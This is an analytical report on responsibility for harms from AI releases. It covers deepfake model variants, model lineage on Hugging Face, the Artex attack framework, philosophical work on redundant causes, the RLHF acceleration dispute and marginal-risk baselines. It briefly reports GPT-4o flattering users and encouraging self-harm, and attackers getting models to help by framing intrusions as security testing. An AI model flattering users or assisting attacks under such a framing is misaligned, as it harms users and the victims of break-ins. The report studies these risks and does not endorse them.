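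Knowing which base model a deepfake variant was built on does not show whether another model would have worked instead. People had been sharing deepfake variants on Civitai for almost two years when Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, so Flux was not necessary for making deepfakes in general. But the number of new "Celebrity" variants jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. In the hand-labelled sample, deepfake variants of Flux had about 722,000 downloads on Civitai within months of its release, nearly as many as the 759,000 for deepfake variants of the much older Stable Diffusion.

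Hawkins and colleagues conclude that Flux made deepfake generators more accessible. This seems reasonable, since the total would not have jumped if people had only switched from one base model to the other. The jump is about the closest these records come to measuring marginal risk. But other things may also have changed that summer, such as the software for making LoRAs or the popularity of Civitai itself, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from Flux's.

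Most of these records don't extend to the harm itself, but there is more direct evidence for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating it, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Producing such an image is already a serious harm, so this evidence links models to harm directly. However, it covers a whole class of models, so the developer of any one of them could still say that the offenders used a different model.

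### Family trees of models

A variant can have variants of its own, so the developer named on a harmful file may be several generations removed from the original developer. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these relations for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using tags in which uploaders declare the parent model and how they changed it. The uploader may have fine-tuned the parent, added an adapter such as a LoRA, merged it with other models, or quantised it (stored its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware). Other tags link a model to the papers it is based on, so the same records can sometimes connect a paper to a distant variant.

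One example is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Only 18 of them were made directly from IBM's model, and 13 of those were quantised copies. The other 128 all descended from two fine-tuned versions among the 18. Most reuse of IBM's model therefore depended on what two other parties had done with it first.

A version of Flux had the most direct descendants of any model on the whole site. That count includes both harmless and harmful variants, so a high count is not evidence of misuse, though it does indicate how many people built on that release.

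Models derived from other models tend to have less documentation. Hugging Face models can have a "model card", a page on which the developer explains how the model works, what it is for and what risks it carries. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that around 30 per cent of derivative models have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". A third of all models on the site have no card, although this is much rarer among models with a declared parent or child.

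Licence terms can also be lost when one model is derived from another. Parent and child models had different licences in about 15 per cent of some 320,000 pairs, and the changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for instance, restricts sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such conditions. Someone who downloads a model derived from one of these children may therefore find neither Google's restrictions nor much information about where the model came from.

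An investigator also cannot reliably identify a model's parent by looking for similar descriptions. Laufer and colleagues compared the tags and other metadata of related models and found that two models derived from the same parent usually resemble each other more than either resembles the parent.

Declared family trees are probably least reliable where harm is most likely, because an uploader with something to hide can leave the parent out. Some researchers are therefore trying to infer lineage without relying on what uploaders declare. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tests one method on five trees that start from Llama and Qwen, two families of open language models. Four of the trees have seven models each and the fifth has nine. The researchers can check every answer because they already know each tree's structure and the task used for fine-tuning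 at each step, such as summarising news articles or translating German. Finding the parent of an anonymous variant among nearly two million candidates is a much larger problem.

### From tools and models to attacks

Reports on the computer break-ins of autumn 2026 start from harm that is known to have happened, and investigators have to work backwards to the tools and models. They have had more success tracing the tools than the models.

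Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published its warning in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November 2026. According to Martin, the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The post named six of the agent frameworks that attackers were using and identified Artex as the predominant one at the time. It did not name any of the models that the frameworks ran on, or estimate how many attacks used open models and how many used illegally resold access to commercial ones.

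That split matters to anyone who releases weights, because an attack that relied on resold access may not have depended on any open release. The warning is good evidence that some of the attacks used open models, but it does not link any named model to an attack.

The FBI had published more detail on 13 November, in its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Artex has no model of its own, so the user connects it to a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, or to one from a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek. Chinese models were the most common on installations that attackers controlled, mainly DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributes this to the models being capable and fairly cheap, and showing no observable safeguards when users presented the work as security testing.

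This is evidence of use, and it is far more specific than the British warning. But it describes a pattern across many installations and does not identify the model used in any particular break-in. It also does not show how the attackers got access to the model. If they paid DeepSeek to run it instead of downloading it, DeepSeek's model contributed to the attacks, but the release of its weights may not have. The FBI groups "open-source or Chinese-origin models" into one category, which makes the two harder to separate.

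The tool, Artex, is easier to link to specific harms. The FBI connects it with attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which the attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people. Martin adds that it was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. This figure counts installations rather than attacks, and it excludes installations behind a firewall.

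Artex's developer had released the tool publicly only that summer, saying it was for authorised security testing. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that the developer acknowledged on 8 October that malicious users had abused the tool, denied responsibility for their crimes and eventually took it down. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained in circulation, so an attack that investigators attribute to "Artex" may have depended on code that somebody else added later. The tool used in such an attack would still derive from the original release, but investigators would have to compare the versions to find out how much of the damage came from the developer's own work.

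Investigators are also more likely to notice conspicuous tools. The British agency observed that current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and warned that future ones might not be. Attacks that used quieter tools would be traced to those tools less often, so Artex may be prominent in the reports partly because it is easy to detect.

Even a complete log of one attack, including the exact versions of the tool and the model, would not show whether the attack depended on that model. Artex works with many models, so investigators would have to test whether any of the others could have done the same job.

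## When someone else would have done the work anyway

Even when records show which model an attacker used, its developer can reply that another model would have worked too. Anyone who publishes a technique can say much the same. According to Fortune (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies many of today's AI systems, told the *New York Times* that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

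Hinton offered this as a consolation and did not develop it into an argument. To clear someone of responsibility, it would need three steps:

1. If I had not done the work, someone else would have.
2. Therefore my work made no difference to the harm.
3. Therefore I have nothing to answer for.

Step 2 follows only if the other person's work would have appeared just as soon and been just as easy to misuse. Step 3 assumes that people are responsible only for the difference they make.

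Philosophers have argued about that assumption in the case of voting. Alvin Goldman holds that each vote for a winning party contributes to its victory and earns the voter some moral credit, even if the party had thousands of votes to spare. The blog post *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015) accepts that spare votes contribute but doubts that this matters morally. Similarly, if T* would have served the laboratories equally well, T can still be a NESS cause of the attack on the hospital, but that alone does not explain why anyone should hold it against the author.

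### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky tries to separate the contributions that matter from those that don't, without requiring that they make a difference. Her account applies to any act that could be part of what causes an outcome. As Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, explains it, such an act can help if two things are still possible when the person acts:

1. The outcome will occur, at least partly because enough people act in this way.
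2. The outcome will fail to occur, at least partly because too few people do.

If either is impossible, the act is superfluous. If both are possible, the act could help, and it does help if it is part of what causes the outcome.

Suppose the passengers on a leaking ship are bailing out water with buckets. The ship also has infallible pumps that will start automatically just before it is too late, but the passengers bail so fast that the pumps never start. Each bucketful is part of what keeps the ship afloat, but it is unnecessary because the pumps would have kept the ship afloat anyway.

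We have to adjust the conditions slightly to apply them to T, because one paper may be enough to give laboratories a cheap method. Here, the relevant kind of act is publishing a training method that Laboratories A and B can afford, and "enough" means at least one such act. Publishing T is then non-superfluous if the attack might still fail to happen partly because nobody publishes such a method.

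If a rival's paper on T* is certain to appear on the same day, the attack can't fail for lack of an affordable method, so publishing T is superfluous. This is true even if both laboratories train with T and never open the rival's paper, in which case T causes the attack in the same way that bailing kept the ship afloat. But if the rival is still running experiments, those experiments might fail, or the rival's employer might keep the results secret. Publishing T is then not superfluous, however likely T* is to appear.

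Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, calls a case "closed" if the outcome is already settled and "open" if it still depends on what people do. She illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop, which seems too little to affect how he feels. In the open version, the men's relief depends on how many people pour. In the closed version, Bill Gates has set up a perfectly reliable machine that will fill the cart whatever anyone does. Nefsky argues that people must have more or stronger reason to pour when the case is open.

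A likely but uncertain substitute weakens the reason against publishing but doesn't remove it. Let *h* be the expected harm if an affordable method becomes available, and *s* the probability that an equally harmful substitute would have appeared just as soon without T. Publishing T then adds (1 − *s*) × *h* to the expected harm, which is a tenth of *h* if *s* is 0.9 and nothing if *s* is 1. Even a small fraction of *h* can be serious when *h* is large. If *h* is 1,000 deaths and *s* is 0.99, publishing T adds ten expected deaths.

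Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, reaches the same result through Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who is offered a job in chemical weapons research and told that another scientist will take it if he refuses. If that is certain, accepting makes no expected difference. If it is uncertain, accepting looks harmful, but the chance that the other scientist would pursue more dangerous research than George could cancel out that harm. An author might similarly fear that a rival would release the same technique with fewer precautions. That fear is a reason to publish first only if publishing first would make the rival hold back or take more care.

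The test applies at the time of acting. Suppose the author publishes T in January, when nobody else is certain to produce anything similar, and another group that worked out T independently publishes it in June. The January paper passes the test, but the June paper fails because a method that anyone can use is already public. The author cannot show that the January paper was superfluous just by pointing to the June paper, since in January the other group might still have failed or given up.

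Even if a substitute was certain, that does not establish step 3. Nefsky treats George's situation as a separate problem, about why people might have reason not to be a cause of harm that will happen anyway. She does not try to solve it with her account of helping, but she thinks such reasons sometimes exist. In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand people each turn a dial that imperceptibly increases the voltage applied to a thousand victims, and together they cause terrible pain. Nefsky finds it intuitive that even the last person has some moral reason not to turn the dial, although by then the full harm is inevitable. So an author who proves that a substitute was certain has answered the charge of making the harm more likely, but may still have to explain why they chose to be involved.

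### Difficulties with Nefsky's account

The conditions refer to acts "of this kind", and it is not obvious which acts that covers. In the desert example, "pouring in a pint" is too narrow, because it excludes someone who pours in nine-tenths of a pint. "Adding water" is broad enough to include someone who adds a single drop, and if all ten thousand people did only that, each thirsty man would get a ten-thousandth of a pint.

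Redundant papers can pass the test if the relevant kind of act is defined too broadly. Suppose T* is certain to appear, which makes T redundant, but the attack also depends on later research into automated break-ins, which may never happen. If the relevant kind of act is "publishing AI research", the attack might still fail because too few people do it, so publishing T counts as non-superfluous. The natural remedy is to count only works that could fill the same role, which means T and its substitutes.

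That still puts papers that make training 1 per cent cheaper in the same category as papers that make it 90 per cent cheaper. Nefsky allows for an account on which there is some reason to add even a molecule of water, provided the reason to add a pint is much stronger. Grading papers by the size of their contribution would solve most of the problem.

Fanciullo raises a different objection by replacing the other people near the desert with a single mechanism that will release either 9,999 pints or none, with the same odds of success as before. Adding one more pint seems pointless, since the outcome depends on the mechanism. Nefsky could say that a mechanism does not act, so too few *acts* of pouring cannot be why the men go thirsty. But then she has to say the same about 9,999 separate mechanisms that each may or may not release one pint, although the extra pint would do exactly what it does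 when the others are people. She would have to say it even if everyone else on earth were in the desert and would die without water.

In another case, the people near the desert do not intend to give up their water, but the floor is so slippery that many of them may fall and spill it into the cart. An unintentional spill is still an act, so on Nefsky's account a person who adds a pint could be helping. Fanciullo thinks this case and the one with 9,999 mechanisms are about equally unlike the original, yet Nefsky's account treats them differently. He concludes that any reason to contribute must depend on what the other people intend.

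That may be right for joint efforts to do good, but it seems wrong for the risk that a paper creates. Whether T adds to the danger should depend on how likely T* is to appear and what people could do with it, not on whether the potential source of T* is a scientist or an automated research system, or whether a rival would publish T* deliberately or leak it by accident. So it is better to drop the requirement that the other contributions be acts. The single mechanism then remains a problem for minor contributions to something that one big decision will settle, such as a small improvement to a model that a company will either release or shelve. It is less of a problem for T, which could by itself give the laboratories a method.

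Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, offer the most promising repair. They first show that Nefsky's test can be too easy to pass. On a game show, two contestants on opposite sides of a wall each win a million dollars if both raise a hand or if neither does. Both raise a hand. Each could have helped to win the money by keeping the hand down if the other had done the same, so on Nefsky's account each had a reason to keep it down. But because the other contestant's hand was up, doing so would have lost them both the money.

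They propose instead that a person has a reason to act in a way that makes a good outcome more *secure*. An outcome that occurs is more secure when more would have had to change to prevent it, and one that does not occur is more secure when less would have had to change to bring it about. For example, suppose three people live by a lake whose ecosystem will collapse if two or more of them use toxic paint on their boats. All three use it, and the ecosystem collapses. If one of them had chosen safe paint, the ecosystem would still have collapsed, but saving it would have taken only one further change instead of two. Each of the three therefore had a reason to choose safe paint.

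Suppose two rival researchers, one with T and the other with T*, have to decide on the same day whether to publish. Both publish, the attack follows, and each can truthfully say that the other's paper would have been enough. On Gunnemyr and Touborg's account, each still had a reason to hold back, because preventing the attack required both to do so, and if one had, only the other's decision would still have had to change. They defend this with a general principle that if people end up with a worse outcome than the best they could have produced by acting differently, at least one of them failed to do something they had reason to do. The principle is persuasive here because without it, two groups that could easily have prevented a harm together could each escape criticism by pointing at the other.

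Gunnemyr and Touborg also reply to Fanciullo's case of the 9,999 mechanisms. Security depends on which alternatives count as relevant possibilities, and these normally include every choice open to the people involved. It is less clear whether the mechanisms' possible failures count. A person has a reason to add water if they do, but not otherwise, which could explain why people's intuitions about the case are weaker. But this leaves a good deal to judgement. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Frank Hindriks objects that a principle built on Gunnemyr and Touborg's account is too flexible and gives the wrong result when people are robustly unwilling to act in a certain way. They have responded to the objection.

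If a rival is determined to publish whatever the author does, it is hard to see what the author would achieve by holding back alone. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, requires that a person have a good enough prospect of helping and be able to raise the probability of the outcome to an appropriate extent. Probability seems the better guide for an author deciding whether to publish. Security is more useful afterwards, when two groups are each using the other as an excuse.

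Helping may also give people only a weak reason to act. The strength of the reason depends on how serious the outcome is, how much the act could contribute and how uncertain the outcome still is. If investment, chip prices and regulation will largely determine whether a harm occurs, one more paper has a small chance of making a small contribution. Nefsky objects that on rival views the chance of making a difference can be so small that it is practically zero, but the reasons her own view provides can weaken in the same way. If she insisted that the mere possibility of helping always provides a strong reason, her opponents could say the same about the mere possibility of making a difference.

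Part of her answer is that duties in these cases are imperfect. People who can help limit climate change have to avoid driving and flying enough of the time, but not every time. This view would fit a developer who releases dozens of minor models, none of which matters much alone. It fits T less well, because a single new technique can have large effects, and a good record over the rest of a career would not justify publishing it.

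Barnett, in *No Free Lunch*, rejects the idea that tiny contributions make no difference. He imagines 10,000 thirsty travellers on a staircase, with one drop of water on the first step, two on the second and so on up to a full pint. The traveller at the bottom moves to the top, and everyone else moves down a step and loses one drop. If one drop never affects anyone's suffering, she is better off and nobody is worse off, so total suffering has fallen merely because people changed places. Barnett concludes that single drops must sometimes matter. But Venkatesh points out that even an act with large effects can fail to make a difference because someone else would have done the same thing. Barnett's argument is about the size of contributions, so it does not help when there is a substitute for T.

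People can also change the facts that the excuse depends on. In *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*, Fanciullo suggests arranging things so that each person's act would make a difference. His earlier article sketches a way to do this, in which each person intends to contribute if and only if enough others intend the same. Similarly, two laboratories could each commit to withholding a technique as long as the other does. If one of them published, it would release the other from its commitment, and could no longer say that the other would have published anyway.

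### Independent discovery and getting there first

The history of science gives step 1 some support. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus separately, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed almost 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. In machine learning, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted a paper in December 2013 on what became known as the variational autoencoder, a model that learns to generate data such as images. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra posted closely related work the following month.

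Such cases show that the ideas and tools of a period can bring a result within reach of several people. They can't be used to work out how often this happens, because a list of repeated discoveries leaves out discoveries that only one person made. It also leaves out people who were close to a result and stopped when someone else announced it. The first omission could make substitutes look more common than they are, and the second could make them look less common, so an author can't estimate the probability *s* from these lists. Evidence about the particular problem is more useful, such as how many groups are working on it and how far they have got.

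The delay before a second discovery also varies widely. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and other botanists did not independently reach similar results until around 1900. The second discoverer may do something different with the result. A company might keep it secret or sell access to it, and an academic might publish the theory without working code.

Making a result available earlier is itself an effect, so step 2 usually fails even when step 1 is true. Suppose a technique makes 20 attacks a month possible until hospitals replace their old computers on a fixed date. If T appears six months before T* would have, it adds 120 attacks. If hospitals instead start replacing their computers only once the attacks begin, the attacks and the replacement both happen six months earlier, and the total may stay the same, although the victims will be different. The harm added by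 a head start therefore depends largely on whether defences follow a fixed schedule or respond to the threat. Venkatesh similarly argues that even if other people would burn whatever fossil fuels one person leaves, slowing the pace of emissions may reduce the harm.

### The dispute over RLHF

The fullest public argument about replaceability in AI concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Typically, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. The developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores from the second. OpenAI used RLHF in training ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

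Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping it would lead to better ways of making advanced AI do what people want. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defends this work against critics in the AI safety community who believe it made AI more useful and profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. His contribution to ChatGPT was remote. Geoffrey Irving's team applied RLHF to language models and finished its first project in 2019, and then Christiano took over the team. Ryan Lowe led the effort to use the results in OpenAI's products, and Christiano believes John Schulman's team built ChatGPT.

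Christiano gives several reasons to think the early work did more good than harm. Researchers can't easily study the harder problems until they have built the basic solution and seen where it fails. He says RLHF also mattered little commercially, because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, works nearly as well. The more important RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. Holding it back might have led to faster and more abrupt progress later, when companies realised how capable their models already were.

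In a footnote he added much later, Christiano makes what he calls a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

A critic who replied under the post thought the effect was much larger. The critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but the critic was using a broad definition of AI investment and put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Ten billion is 2 to 5 per cent of that, and Christiano was probably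 happy to accept that share.

They still disagreed about how much time this was. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into advanced AI than most AI investment does, and that there was some chance the release had made the race between companies much worse.

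| Question | Christiano | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| How far did ChatGPT's release bring advanced AI forward? | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF? | Little, since training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect | At least half |
| Would others have developed RLHF? | Yes, when it mattered commercially | Doubtful, since no independent laboratory focused on capabilities had done so |

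If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, the critic's figures imply that it brought advanced AI forward by four to eight weeks. On Christiano's view, RLHF accounts for only a small part of a one-to-four-week acceleration. Neither result measures the effect of the early research, because someone else might have developed RLHF in time for ChatGPT. All of these figures are guesses, but they at least separate questions that people often treat as one.

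On RLHF's share of the effect, Christiano argued that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. He compared two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and thought that text-davinci-003, the only one trained with full RLHF, was only modestly better. But according to other participants in the discussion, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so it too learned from human judgements. The comparison therefore shows what full RLHF added to a simpler use of human ratings, not what would have happened without research on human feedback.

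The critic cited contrary evidence from Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023 and that became known for hostile replies. The critic relied on an outside observer's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and argued that the next-best method had produced a product that wasn't commercially viable. One participant answered that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it often repeated itself and older models without RLHF did not. The critic accepted that poor data might be the explanation. Another participant suggested that RLHF makes only a modest difference to a model's good answers and does more to help it avoid bad ones. If so, both sides could be partly right, since a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about its worst replies.

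Christiano also argued that the critic was giving ChatGPT too much credit, given everything else that affected investment, including the invention of transformers (the architecture behind modern language models) and Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI. He said the effects of all these things have to add up to 100 per cent. Another participant replied with the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started a successful company without the other. The company's whole impact depended on each founder, so their separate effects add up to twice that impact. This reply is correct. Several early works can each be a but-for cause of the same harm, so a large effect for one does not rule out a large effect for another.

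Whether others would have developed RLHF without Christiano depends on who counts as "others". The critic noted that, apart from OpenAI, only Anthropic had its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that Schulman would have done RLHF, or something equally good, without him. The critic was not convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialisation. The critic seems right to count only groups that Christiano's work didn't influence, since a group's adopting RLHF because of his work doesn't show that others would have developed it without him. But the lack of independent RLHF systems is only weak evidence that nobody else would have developed one. Other laboratories may not have needed RLHF yet, and once OpenAI had published its methods they had no reason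 to invent their own.

One commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had no net effect if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing AI capabilities if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing things "sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main kind of effect most work in science and engineering has. By the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models would also have had no effect on AI progress, because someone else would have done it. If nobody else would have developed RLHF, its harms would still have to be weighed against its benefits.

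Christiano's reply defeats the dilemma, but it also means he can't apply replaceability selectively. If RLHF arrived a year early, safety researchers had an extra year to study it and companies had an extra year to make money from it. The case for the early work therefore depends on how much safety researchers gained from the head start, which Christiano concedes he miscalculated. He had expected more advanced methods that build on RLHF to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. He thinks the strongest argument against his work is that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches that worked better at a smaller scale.

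## How copying and successive releases change each contribution

Christiano and his critic argued about what rivals would have done without the early work on RLHF. Publishing a work also changes what rivals do. People copy it, modify it and build competing versions, so a work that nobody could have replaced in its first month may have a dozen substitutes two years later. *Diffusion* here means this spread of knowledge, weights and tools through copying, teaching and reuse, and is unrelated to the diffusion models that generate images.

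### How papers, weights and tools spread

Copies cost almost nothing to make, and the original developer cannot recall them. Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face at the time of their paper. A hosting site can still delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. Determined ones can look for a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected model but can't make anyone replace the old one.

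People then adapt their copies, sometimes with unintended results. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licences do little to stop deliberate misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

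Skill and money still limit what someone can do with a copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) classifies attackers by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A download provides none of these directly, though a capable model can make up for some missing skill or knowledge. The remaining limits matter more for some kinds of work than for others.

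| | Papers | Weights | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Almost free, and people also pass on the ideas through teaching and later papers | Almost free, though the files can be very large | Almost free |
| Recall | A journal can retract a paper, but readers keep what they learned | A host can delete the files, but existing copies still work | A developer can take a tool down, but existing copies still work |
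| Adaptation | Readers can change any part of a method, but have to build the system themselves | Users can fine-tune a model cheaply, but can't rebuild it without the training code and data | Programmers can edit the code directly |
| Remaining limits | Expertise, data and the cost of training | Hardware to run the model and skill to direct it | Often a model or some other service that the tool needs |

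Combining works can remove these limits. For example, a company can close the account of someone who runs Artex on its closed model, but running Artex on downloaded weights requires no such account.

### More attacks for each work, more works for each attack

In the hospital example, Laboratory A's model and the attacker's act together formed a sufficient set for the harm. If a thousand people download the model, each copy can form another such set with a different attacker and target, because one attacker's use of the model doesn't prevent anyone else from using it. As copies spread, a single release can therefore contribute to many harms.

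Copying also makes each redistributor easier to replace. If the attacker got the variant from one website, the owner of that site can say that a dozen others offered the same file. Laboratory A can't use this excuse, because none of those sites would have had the file if the laboratory had not released the model.

Competing models can replace the original release. Suppose 110 people want to carry out an attack this year. Ten can run only Laboratory A's model, ten can run only Laboratory B's, and the other 90 can run either. If only A's model exists, there are 100 attacks, and all of them depend on it. Once B releases its model, there are 110 attacks. If the 90 divide evenly between the two models, each model is a NESS cause of 55 attacks. However, each is a but-for cause of only ten, because without it the other 45 attackers would have used the competing model. Together, the two models are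 a but-for cause of all 110 attacks.

B's release has reduced the number of attacks that depend on A's model from 100 to ten, although A's model has not changed and the total number of attacks has risen. With more models of the same kind, the attackers behind those ten might also find an alternative. Every developer could then truthfully say that its own release made no difference, even though attacks would be more common than when only one model was available.

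The calculation changes if B built its model using A's, for instance by fine-tuning A's model or training a new one on its outputs. Neither model would then have existed without A's release, and all 110 attacks would depend on A. An analyst therefore needs to check whether a later model descends from an earlier one before counting it as a substitute.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

Any estimate of marginal risk compares a release with a baseline. Other industries made such comparisons before AI developers did. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied the concept to open models in a 2024 paper that Zhang and others still cite.

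A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. A developer can compare the model with unaided people, the technology of 2023, its own previous model or a competitor's. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk of a scenario first without language models and then with them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that organisations have no shared baseline, so two developers can report the same marginal risk and mean different things.

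According to Williams and colleagues, at least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) had safety policies in October 2025 that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's policy put a model in its critical category only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This is the but-for test, and it has the same problem here as in the case of the two late contractors. If two public models could each enable the same attack, neither would qualify as critical.

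Anthropic and OpenAI used the comparison to decide when they could relax their safeguards. Either company might do so if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk, and said it would also press the US government to regulate. OpenAI said it would do so only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully, and that it would announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

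Williams and colleagues doubt that risk would stay the same. For that to happen, attackers would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Even then, the argument would apply only to misuse. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms the people who use it, so a second such chatbot harms more people.

Williams and colleagues also consider a worker at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. No company could have prevented the illness by protecting the worker at its own mine, but some courts would still hold every company liable. Under the NESS test, each exposure is a cause, just as each of the three techniques was a cause when any two would have saved enough money.

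A company's marginal risk can fall because its competitors have become more dangerous. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* objects to the concept with the example of a careless laboratory that has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic and then learns that other laboratories are doing similar work. A reader replied that there are only three to ten leading AI developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. The author answered with an example of three developers that each have an independent 80 per cent chance, presumably of causing a catastrophe. Two of them together have a 96 per cent chance of causing at least one, and all three have a 99.2 per cent chance, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

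As when T has a likely substitute, the third developer makes a difference only if nobody else causes the harm, and the chance of that here is 4 per cent. The 3.2 points are a correct estimate of what the third developer could achieve by stopping alone. They are not a sensible measure of how carefully it behaves, because the figure would rise to 80 points if the other two shut down, even if its own behaviour stayed the same.

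### Ten releases that each pass

Developers can together create a large risk even if each measures marginal risk perfectly. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases from successive releases can add up to a substantial one, even if each looks acceptable. They cite a 2025 workshop paper by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, which the conference's website appears to list as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. Its abstract contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available and so rises with every release.

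Suppose ten developers each release an open-weight model, one after another, and each release adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. Suppose also that a rule forbids any release that adds more than two points.

| Release | Added risk after this release | Compared with the world just before it | Compared with the world before release 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 1 point, passes | 1 point, passes |
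| 2 | 2 points | 1 point, passes | 2 points, passes |
| 3 | 3 points | 1 point, passes | 3 points, fails |
| 10 | 10 points | 1 point, passes | 10 points, fails |

With the moving baseline, all ten releases pass and the total is ten points. The rule with that baseline would also have allowed ten releases of two points each, for a total of 20 points. With the fixed baseline, the third release fails, and if everyone obeys the rule, the total stays at two points.

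Which releases are responsible for the ten points depends on why the risk went up. If each model helps with a different kind of attack, each release is responsible for its own point, and no single developer is responsible for the total. Even the fixed baseline then works only if the earlier releases are counted as well. Someone who tested the seventh model alone against the technology of 2023 would find one point of risk and judge it acceptable.

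Or perhaps each model can do everything its predecessor could, plus one more dangerous thing. The tenth model alone would be enough for all ten points, although it added only one to what the ninth already made possible. Without the first release, the total would still be ten, unless later developers had built on that model. The first developer can therefore cite the later models to minimize its own contribution, and the tenth can cite the earlier ones. If somebody uses the tenth model for an attack that the third could have supported, the tenth release is a NESS cause of that attack and the third is not. The tenth developer can't shift responsibility to the third just because the third model made such attacks possible first.

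In either case, each developer has to answer for what its own model added or enabled. Whoever wrote a rule that limits single releases but ignores the total has to answer for that omission. One could also fairly ask the ten developers, as a group, why none of them tracked the total.

With a fixed baseline, the third model fails only because it came later, even though it is no more dangerous than the first, so developers would have a reason to hurry. A baseline from 2023 is also little help in estimating what one decision can achieve now. When six models are already out, withholding the seventh prevents one point of risk, not seven. A regulator therefore needs a moving baseline to estimate the effect of that decision and a fixed one to decide whether the series has gone too far.

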